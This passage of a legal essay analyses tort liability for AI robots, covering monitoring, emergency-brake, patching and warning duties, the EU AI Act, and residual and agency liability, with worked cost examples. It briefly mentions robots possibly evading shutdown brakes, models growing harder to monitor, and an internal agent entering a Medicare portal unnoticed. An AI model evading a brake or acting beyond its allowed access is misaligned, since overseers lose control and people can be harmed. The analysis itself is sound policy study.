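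Anonymous data also makes the duty to inform harder to fulfill, since a company cannot warn someone it cannot identify. As a compromise, the company could let software scan everything but show names and content to staff only after a serious alarm. Rachum-Twaig does not discuss this conflict.

### Emergency brakes

An emergency brake would let someone shut a robot down or make it "unintelligent at the press of a button". Rachum-Twaig does not explain what an unintelligent robot would do, but presumably it would follow simple fixed rules. The home-security robot, for example, might become an ordinary lock that opens with a key. Switching to simple rules will often be safer than cutting the power, since a surgical robot that stops halfway through an operation could do more harm than the original fault.

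An emergency brake requires even less foresight than a monitor, because the person using it only has to notice in time that something is wrong. OpenAI could presumably have stopped the Medicare agent at any moment if anyone had known what it was doing. Rachum-Twaig says that companies with a duty to monitor might also have to shut robots down remotely. He concedes that a brake may not always be possible and that, on some "dystopic" predictions, robots might get around it.

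A designer who builds an emergency brake can still be liable, because someone has to decide whether to use it. The best person to decide may be the user, the operator, or the designer monitoring the robot. Rachum-Twaig says nobody is liable for letting the robot run if stopping it would have been unreasonable.

Stopping a robot carelessly could also be negligent, especially if a company does it remotely and cannot see what the robot is doing. Suppose an alarm indicates that a security robot has locked someone in, and one in ten such alarms has been correct. If a real lock-in causes $50,000 of harm on average, the expected cost of doing nothing is $5,000. If switching the robot off creates an expected burglary loss of $500, the company should do it. But it should not switch off a robot that is lifting a frail patient out of a bath. The one-in-ten figure comes from past alarms, so monitoring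 also helps companies and courts judge when to use the brake.

Rachum-Twaig says that leaving out the emergency brake could be a design defect. This makes sense under the Restatement's test, since the same robot with a brake would be a reasonable alternative design. But it is hard to reconcile with his view that the test suits AI-based robots badly because it covers only foreseeable risks. A court that requires a brake because robots in general may need stopping is treating a very general risk as foreseeable. It could use the same reasoning to require other general precautions, such as limits on which doors a robot can lock. Design-defect law may therefore be more useful here than he allows.

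### Support and patching

The third duty is to keep supporting robots after release, and to recall and patch them when monitoring reveals a problem. Rachum-Twaig compares it to existing duties to warn about products or recall them after sale. For recalls, his duty would be a larger change than the comparison suggests. Under the Restatement, a seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if the government has ordered a recall, or if the seller has started one voluntarily and handled it carelessly. Rachum-Twaig's duty would instead depend on what the designer learns from monitoring. In the EU, manufacturers can already be liable under the new product liability directive for failing to supply safety updates.

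He points out that recalling a robot is harder than recalling a car. If one car has badly designed brakes, every car of that model has them. But robots that learn after sale have different experiences, so one may develop a fault the others don't share. Suppose 12 of 500 security robots lock someone in during a year. If the cause is something all the robots have in common, the designer should patch all 500. If those 12 learned the behavior in unusual households, patching the rest could be useless or even harmful.

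Rachum-Twaig thinks monitoring would let designers make "statistical or case-specific inferences" about this. For instance, they could look for something the 12 households have in common and patch any other robot in a similar home. The problem is smaller for AI systems that run as an online service, because many users share the same model and the developer can update it for all of them at once.

Patching a learned behavior can be difficult too, because there may be no faulty line of code to correct. The designer may have to retrain the system, which can change other behavior. A careless patch could therefore be negligent for the same reason as a careless shut-down, though Rachum-Twaig does not say so. He also does not say how long support has to last, which matters a lot for a household robot that may still be in use after its maker has lost interest in it.

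### Will companies look for problems?

Ramakrishnan's worry that liability discourages companies from investigating risks seriously challenges these duties. A company can cite its investigation as evidence of reasonable care. But the findings may also help a victim prove what caused the harm, and may show that the company knew about the danger, which could lead to punitive damages. In other dangerous industries, regulators push companies to test and disclose anyway. Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is worse in AI because no comparable regulator exists and society relies so heavily on developers to understand the risks.

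The presumption of negligence answers only part of this worry, because the monitoring duty covers robots in operation, and much of what Ramakrishnan wants companies to investigate should happen before release. The records can also restore the incentive to avoid looking closely. To see how, suppose the security company can choose between token monitoring that satisfies the letter of the rule and thorough monitoring that records every lock-in. An accident costs $2 million, and all the other figures are invented too:

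| What the company does | Cost of precautions | Yearly chance of an accident | Victim's chance of winning | Company's expected cost | Total expected cost, including harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | $0 | 5% | 100% | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Token monitoring | $10,000 | 5% | 20% | $30,000 | $110,000 |
| Thorough monitoring | $40,000 | 2% | 80% | $72,000 | $80,000 |
| Thorough monitoring and a fix | $55,000 | 0.5% | 20% | $57,000 | $65,000 |

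Token monitoring is the cheapest option for the company but the worst for everyone else, because it costs $10,000 and prevents nothing. Thorough monitoring without a fix is expensive for the company because its own records show that it knew about the lock-ins. Adding the fix lowers the company's costs, but token monitoring is still cheaper. If token monitoring did not satisfy the duty, it would cost the company $110,000, and the company would choose thorough monitoring and the fix.

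Rachum-Twaig makes the disincentive somewhat worse by suggesting that monitoring could lead to strict or vicarious liability. A company that expected this would have a reason to learn as little about its robots as the rule allowed. To avoid a similar disincentive to make repairs, federal courts generally do not let victims use a repair made after their accident to prove negligence or a defect. Monitoring records have no such protection, and protecting them would deprive victims of the evidence that Rachum-Twaig wants monitoring to produce.

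His duties do deal well with one of Ramakrishnan's examples. A developer can offer a model as an online service, which keeps logs, or publish it for anyone to download. If a criminal uses a downloaded copy in a cyberattack, the victims will often struggle to prove which model was involved, so a developer can reduce its liability by choosing the riskier kind of release. Under Rachum-Twaig's rules, the developer would be presumed negligent, because it cannot monitor, stop or patch copies that other people run. But this may go too far, since even a developer that publishes a harmless model could not avoid the presumption. Ramakrishnan notes that publication can also do good, for example by allowing outside safety research.

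### How good does monitoring have to be?

The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that the most advanced models are becoming harder to oversee. This makes it hard to set a monitoring standard. Suppose the best available monitor catches half of a robot's harmful acts. Every company would be presumed negligent if the law required 90%, but a 50% requirement would give companies immunity from products liability even though their monitors missed half of the harmful acts.

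The difficulty arises because Rachum-Twaig uses the same standard to decide both whether a company is presumed negligent and whether it gets immunity. Separate standards would be better. A company that uses the best monitor it reasonably can is not careless, so it should not be presumed negligent. It should get immunity only if the monitor works well, which testers could measure by making robots misbehave and counting how often the alarm goes off. They would need to repeat the test after major updates, since the monitor may not work on the updated robot.

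Ramakrishnan suggests penalties that could support such a standard. Legislatures could impose extra damages on a developer that harms someone if it did not take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident, or did not hire independent experts to investigate such risks. For some catastrophic harms, they could also penalize a developer for not using a precaution that a comparable developer already used, so a company that adopted a better monitor would put pressure on others to match it. He doubts these penalties would be enough without the advance regulation he calls for.

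### The EU's version

The EU's AI Act (2024) imposes similar duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or as safety components in some products. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them, notice anomalies and, where appropriate, bring the system to a safe stop. Requiring a safe stop partly addresses Rachum-Twaig's concern about careless shut-downs. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyze data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate.

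These articles were due to apply from August 2, 2026, or a year later for AI in products that already need safety checks under other EU laws, such as medical devices. In 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone those dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. On that timetable, no company has to comply yet.

The Act describes companies' duties in more detail than Rachum-Twaig does, and regulators can enforce it before anyone is hurt. But it covers fewer systems, and many of the robots he has in mind would not count as high-risk. Article 20 requires companies to inform the businesses that distribute or use the system, and to inform regulators if the risk is serious enough. It does not require them to inform potential victims. The Act also generally exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, so an internal agent like the one that entered the Medicare portal might fall outside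 all three articles.

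## Who bears the duties: designers, operators and end-users

Rachum-Twaig assigns each duty to the party "better situated" to perform it. This test is adapted from one that the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff proposed for strict liability in 1972, under which liability falls on the party best able to weigh accidents against precautions and act on the result.

Rachum-Twaig asks for less because he thinks that often nobody can do that analysis for an AI-based robot. He looks instead for a party that can install a monitor, press a button or send out a patch. That party also risks less, since it does not have to pay for every accident.

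The better-situated test is hard to apply in advance, but fixed duties should tell companies what to do before an accident. Suppose the company that runs the home-security robots bought them from a separate designer, and both could monitor them. If only the better-situated company has the duty, each may think the other has it, and they will not find out which does until a court decides. If both have it, they may pay for two monitoring systems when one would do. They could agree in their contract on who monitors the robots, but the contract would not bind the person locked in, who has not signed it. A lawmaker could instead name the responsible party for each kind of robot, though Rachum-Twaig does not suggest this.

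The responsible party may also change once someone detects an anomaly. Rachum-Twaig says that only the party best situated to prevent the harm should then be liable for it. If the designer noticed the lock-ins and told the operator, and the operator did nothing, the operator would be liable. This gives the designer a good reason to pass on warnings quickly, but it could also let off a designer that was able to shut the robots down itself.

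Rachum-Twaig mentions a duty of loyalty as another possible basis for the duties, an idea he takes from the legal scholars Jack Balkin and Rebecca Crootof. This basis would change whom the duties protect. Loyalty to customers is a good reason to stop a personal assistant from leaking its owner's medical records, but it does little to protect a pedestrian or a visitor. It would also give end-users no duties, since the company owes loyalty to them.

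### The three parties

Rachum-Twaig thinks designers perhaps know more than anyone else about how to build a robot, but may know no more than others about how it will behave over its life. He therefore questions how far the law should hold them accountable. Yet when he discusses patching, he says that if anyone can understand the risks and how to prevent them, it is the designers. These statements are compatible if the second refers to designers who already have monitoring data.

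Which party best understands the risks also depends on how people use the robot. In Rachum-Twaig's examples, a company operating a medical robot will generally understand the procedure's risks better than the patient. But a parent who leaves a general-purpose assistant in charge of the children may understand the risks better than the company that made the assistant.

Operators matter because companies will supply many robots as services. Rachum-Twaig imagines a spa that uses robotic masseuses, and an online service whose AI DJ plays music at an event through the customer's sound system. The customer does not own the robot in either case. Rachum-Twaig does not discuss how the duties would apply, but they would probably be divided differently in the two cases. The spa should control the masseuse's emergency brake because its staff can stop the robot if it presses too hard. They probably cannot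 retrain it, so the designer would have to supply any patch. The DJ service may have written its own software and be able to patch it, but the customer should control the emergency brake because only people at the event can hear that the music is dangerously loud.

Aviation offers a precedent for holding operators liable. Guerra, Parisi and Pi report in *Liability for robots I* (2021) that airlines are liable for accidents caused by autopilots, while manufacturers usually are not. One reason is that an autopilot that meets federal safety requirements is unlikely to pose a foreseeable risk. Another is that pilots have a duty to monitor the autopilot and override it if it becomes unsafe. The precedent fits a spa less well, because a spa has no equivalent of a trained pilot and may have little insurance.

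Courts usually consider an end-user's conduct only when deciding whether to reduce or reject the user's own claim, for instance because the user modified the product. Rachum-Twaig expects users to become defendants too, because a robot that learns from the people around it may harm a third party as a result of one user's behavior. He contrasts this with a user who stabs a neighbor with a kitchen knife, causing the harm directly.

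Rachum-Twaig's article opens with a case that could test this idea. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned conversation from Twitter, and shut it down after it posted racist and misogynist messages. Many users influenced Tay, so it would be hard to tell which one caused a particular message. Users who chatted with it innocently could argue that the result was unforeseeable, though those who set out to corrupt it hardly could. Microsoft was also much better placed than users to control what Tay learned and to switch it off.

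The table below shows who most plausibly bears each duty. "Stated" means Rachum-Twaig says so, and "inferred" means it follows from his reasoning.

| Duty | Designer | Operator | End-user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor the robot | Stated | Stated | None |
| Warn potential victims | Inferred, if it monitors | Inferred, if it monitors | None |
| Build in an emergency brake | Stated | None | None |
| Use the brake | Stated, if it monitors | Stated | Stated |
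| Support, recall and patch | Stated | Inferred: install patches, withdraw faulty robots | Inferred: install patches, return recalled robots |

End-users fit the scheme badly. Rachum-Twaig introduces the duties as a standard for designers and operators, but then says that failing to meet it will trigger liability for "designers, operators, or end-users". It would make no sense to presume a user negligent because the designer left out a brake for stopping the robot. A user could be at fault for not pressing the brake, but only if stopping the robot was reasonable, and a court would judge that largely as it would in any negligence case. The presumption therefore adds little to the claims that victims can already bring against users.

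### Several defendants

Rachum-Twaig wants courts to consider everyone who may have contributed to an accident, but he offers no formula for dividing liability among them. He cites the existing rules, under which people who cause an indivisible harm are jointly liable for it, and people who cause separable harms are each liable for their own part.

Whether defendants are jointly liable can matter a lot to the victim. Suppose the operator of the security robots did not monitor them, the designer left out the brake, and the owner's daughter suffers a $2 million injury. A jury puts 60% of the fault on the operator and 40% on the designer, which is bankrupt. The daughter can collect the full $2 million from the operator if the two are jointly liable, but only $1.2 million if each owes just its own share. American states differ on which rule applies.

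Presumed negligence makes it harder to set each defendant's percentage of the loss. A jury normally compares how careless each defendant was, but the presumption establishes only that both were careless. The jury would have to estimate how much difference monitoring or a brake would have made, which would be difficult without monitoring records.

Fairness might help divide the loss when the parties are equally ignorant of the risks. On one view, whoever profits from a risky activity should pay for the harm it causes. Rachum-Twaig replies in a footnote that users may gain more from a robot than its manufacturer does, and that the argument changes when one user's robot harms another user. He promises to say more about fairness in his discussion of the three parties, but does not return to it there. This is a significant gap, because the fairness argument does not depend on anyone being able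 to foresee the harm.

### The driver as supervisor

Rachum-Twaig and Perl propose a "supervisor" role for drivers of semi-autonomous cars (the industry's "Level 3"), which gives this kind of end-user a much clearer position. Drivers take over from these cars badly when they are tired, rely too much on the car or do not know what is happening on the road. Their liability would therefore depend on whether they received adequate alerts and data about the road and the car's status.

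Shany (2023), in *Shared Liability for Semi Autonomous Vehicles*, a research report from the Hebrew University, also argues that once the automated system takes control, the human is no longer responsible for the driving and has only "supervisory liability". This liability applies only if the system gave the human enough information to intervene effectively. Manufacturers have to supply that information, and the human has to stay vigilant enough to use it.

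Much depends on what counts as an adequate alert. At 70 miles per hour a car travels about 100 feet a second, so even a very clear alert is useless if it comes one second before a crash. The Scottish Law Commission, working with its counterpart for England and Wales, has considered a similar role, the "user-in-charge". It calls for a clear signal that reaches more than one of the senses, and enough time for the person to understand the situation. It also concludes that this person should not have to monitor the car, so their burden would be lighter than Shany's.

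Giving drivers more information will not always help. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) cites research suggesting that very specific explanations of what a car is doing can make drivers more anxious without making them feel safer. It also points out that drivers may not be able to tell a Level 3 car from a good Level 2 car, which needs constant supervision. A driver could therefore wait for an alert when the law expects them to be watching the road.

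In *Several Thoughts Following the Fatal Uber Accident in Tempe* (Hebrew University of Jerusalem, 2018), Perl argued that liability for preventing accidents could not rest on a human supervisor. He discussed a self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The test driver looked up about a second before the crash. Perl thought it unrealistic to expect someone with nothing to do to stay alert, and he warned that older drivers might respond more slowly.

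Making liability depend on alerts partly answers that objection, because the supervisor would not be liable for missing something the car never alerted them to. It would also be better than blaming the human by default. JURIST's *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law* (2023) describes two crashes in which automation was controlling the brakes, speed and steering. Prosecutors charged the human operators anyway, on the theory that they were ultimately responsible for safety.

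The 2025 supervisor proposal mostly develops the 2020 scheme, but it protects a different person. Under the 2020 scheme, a company that failed to monitor its robot would be presumed negligent, which helps the victim. Under the 2025 proposal, a driver whose car failed to alert them would be protected from liability, which does not help an injured pedestrian unless the manufacturer or someone else has to pay instead.

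In 2020, Rachum-Twaig thought no-fault insurance could work for self-driving cars, but in their 2025 article he and Perl raise difficulties with coverage and premiums for semi-autonomous ones. They also call for regulation to divide responsibility between human and machine, whereas he had previously left open who would write the rules.

### When everyone complied

Under Rachum-Twaig's scheme, a stranger injured by a robot bears the loss if the designer, operator and user all performed their duties and the stranger cannot prove negligence. He acknowledges that David Vladeck, a law professor who wrote about liability for AI in 2014, argues instead that the law should compensate any harm caused by AI, because otherwise victims will go without a remedy.

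Rachum-Twaig argues that under any theory of tort law, victims have to bear some losses themselves. On an economic theory, the law should award compensation when it is efficient, for instance because it deters carelessness or makes people bear the costs they impose on others. On a corrective justice theory, the law should award compensation only if the injurer had a duty to the victim not to cause the injury.

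Rachum-Twaig is right that tort law does not compensate every harm, but economic theory may support Vladeck in this case. Suppose a delivery robot earns its operator $3 a trip and causes an average of $4 a trip in injuries that no reasonable precaution would prevent. Each trip leaves society $1 worse off, but an operator who does not pay for the injuries will keep running the robot. Negligence law is unlikely to stop this, because courts usually ask whether people took enough care and seldom whether they should have done less of the activity. Rachum-Twaig worries that designers who cannot estimate their liability will supply too few robots, which is a worse problem than overuse for some robots but not for others.

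### Making the manufacturer pay for the rest

In *Liability for robots II* (2021), Guerra, Parisi and Pi propose manufacturer residual liability, a rule that would compensate the stranger. If only the operator or only the victim was negligent, that person bears the loss. If both were negligent, one of them bears it or they split it, depending on which version of negligence law applies. If neither was negligent, the manufacturer pays, whether or not the robot was defective.

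The rule would cover accidents in which a robot encounters a situation nobody foresaw. Guerra and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has no information that a stretch of road is unusually slippery, or that teenagers drag race on a certain street. Ordinary products liability would not treat the missing information as a design flaw.

Their argument about incentives has five steps:

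1. Operators can avoid liability by taking due care, so they take it.
2. Victims can recover only if they were careful, so they take care too.
3. The manufacturer therefore expects to pay for all the remaining accidents. Its total cost is r + (wz/r)pL, where r is its spending on safety research, w is how much operators use the robot, z is how much victims do things that expose them to it, p is the probability of an accident given everyone's care, and L is the loss.
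4. The manufacturer minimizes this cost by spending on research until (wz/r²)pL = 1, when the last dollar of research saves exactly one dollar in accidents. That is also the best amount for society.
5. Competing manufacturers include the expected liability in their prices. Safer robots are therefore cheaper, and buyers choose them even if they cannot judge safety for themselves.

Suppose spending $5 million on research leaves $20 million in expected accident costs, spending $10 million leaves $10 million, and spending $20 million leaves $5 million. The totals are $25 million, $20 million and $25 million, so the manufacturer spends $10 million. If it did not have to pay for accidents, it would have no reason under this model to spend even $5 million.

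Guerra and colleagues acknowledge that careful operators may use their robots too much, because under this rule they never pay for accidents. The manufacturer can correct this by charging for use. If it expects $10 million in liability over 100 million miles of driving, it can charge ten cents a mile. But it cannot charge bystanders, who may still expose themselves to too much risk.

The rule gives manufacturers reasons to monitor their robots without requiring them to. They need records of use to set the fee, and evidence if they want to show that an operator or victim was negligent. They also save money by finding and fixing faults. This is an advantage over a fixed monitoring duty, which a company may try to satisfy as cheaply as possible.

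Guerra and colleagues agree with Rachum-Twaig that manufacturers often do not know a robot's limitations when they build it, and that courts struggle to judge whether a manufacturer did enough. They conclude that the manufacturer should decide how much to spend on safety and pay for the accidents that remain, whereas Rachum-Twaig concludes that strict liability is pointless if the manufacturer cannot get the information it needs. The disagreement therefore depends on whether research can reduce risks that nobody has yet identified. Guerra and colleagues assume in their model that it can. If it cannot, their rule would still compensate victims but would not make robots safer.

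The model also fits some of Rachum-Twaig's robots poorly. Guerra and colleagues exclude fully autonomous robots and assume that a human operator has some control, even if only to maintain the robot or respond to its warnings. They also assume that the results of safety research last, because a manufacturer will not forget how to build a safer robot, but a robot that keeps learning after sale could become less safe. A manufacturer that has gone out of business cannot pay or issue updates. Guerra and colleagues therefore suggest inspecting robots periodically and treating the use of obsolete ones as negligence.

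### The employer analogy

Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, also supports strict liability, but would impose it on whoever controls the AI system, as *respondeat superior* makes employers vicariously liable for their employees. An AI system has no money of its own, so its human "principal" would pay for the harm it does. Lior argues that the principal is best suited to prevent accidents, insure against them and decide how much to use the system, while the victim can do little to protect herself. This reasoning is close to Rachum-Twaig's test, but Lior uses it to decide who pays for the accident.

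Rachum-Twaig objects to agency arguments because nobody controls how an unpredictable robot does its work. This is a good objection to the claim that a robot already counts as an employee under existing law, but it is weaker against Lior, who defends the analogy based on the incentives it would create and denies that AI systems should have human-like rights or duties. A company can decide whether and where to use a robot even if it can't predict everything the robot does.

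Identifying the principal is harder. Lior treats this as a separate problem and allows for several principals. The spa is an obvious principal for its robotic masseuses. But if a family buys a home robot that keeps receiving updates from its designer, both the family and the designer have some control over it. Making the family strictly liable would be harsh, because they cannot inspect or repair the software.

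If a robot masseuse injured a client even though everyone had taken care, the client would bear the loss under Rachum-Twaig's scheme, the manufacturer would pay under manufacturer residual liability, and the spa would probably pay under Lior's. Making the spa pay would encourage it to look for safer robots, but Guerra and colleagues think it is better to start with the manufacturer. A manufacturer can pass the cost of accidents on to operators through its prices, whereas operators cannot as easily make a manufacturer do more research. A small spa would have little influence over a large manufacturer, and one serious injury might bankrupt the spa.
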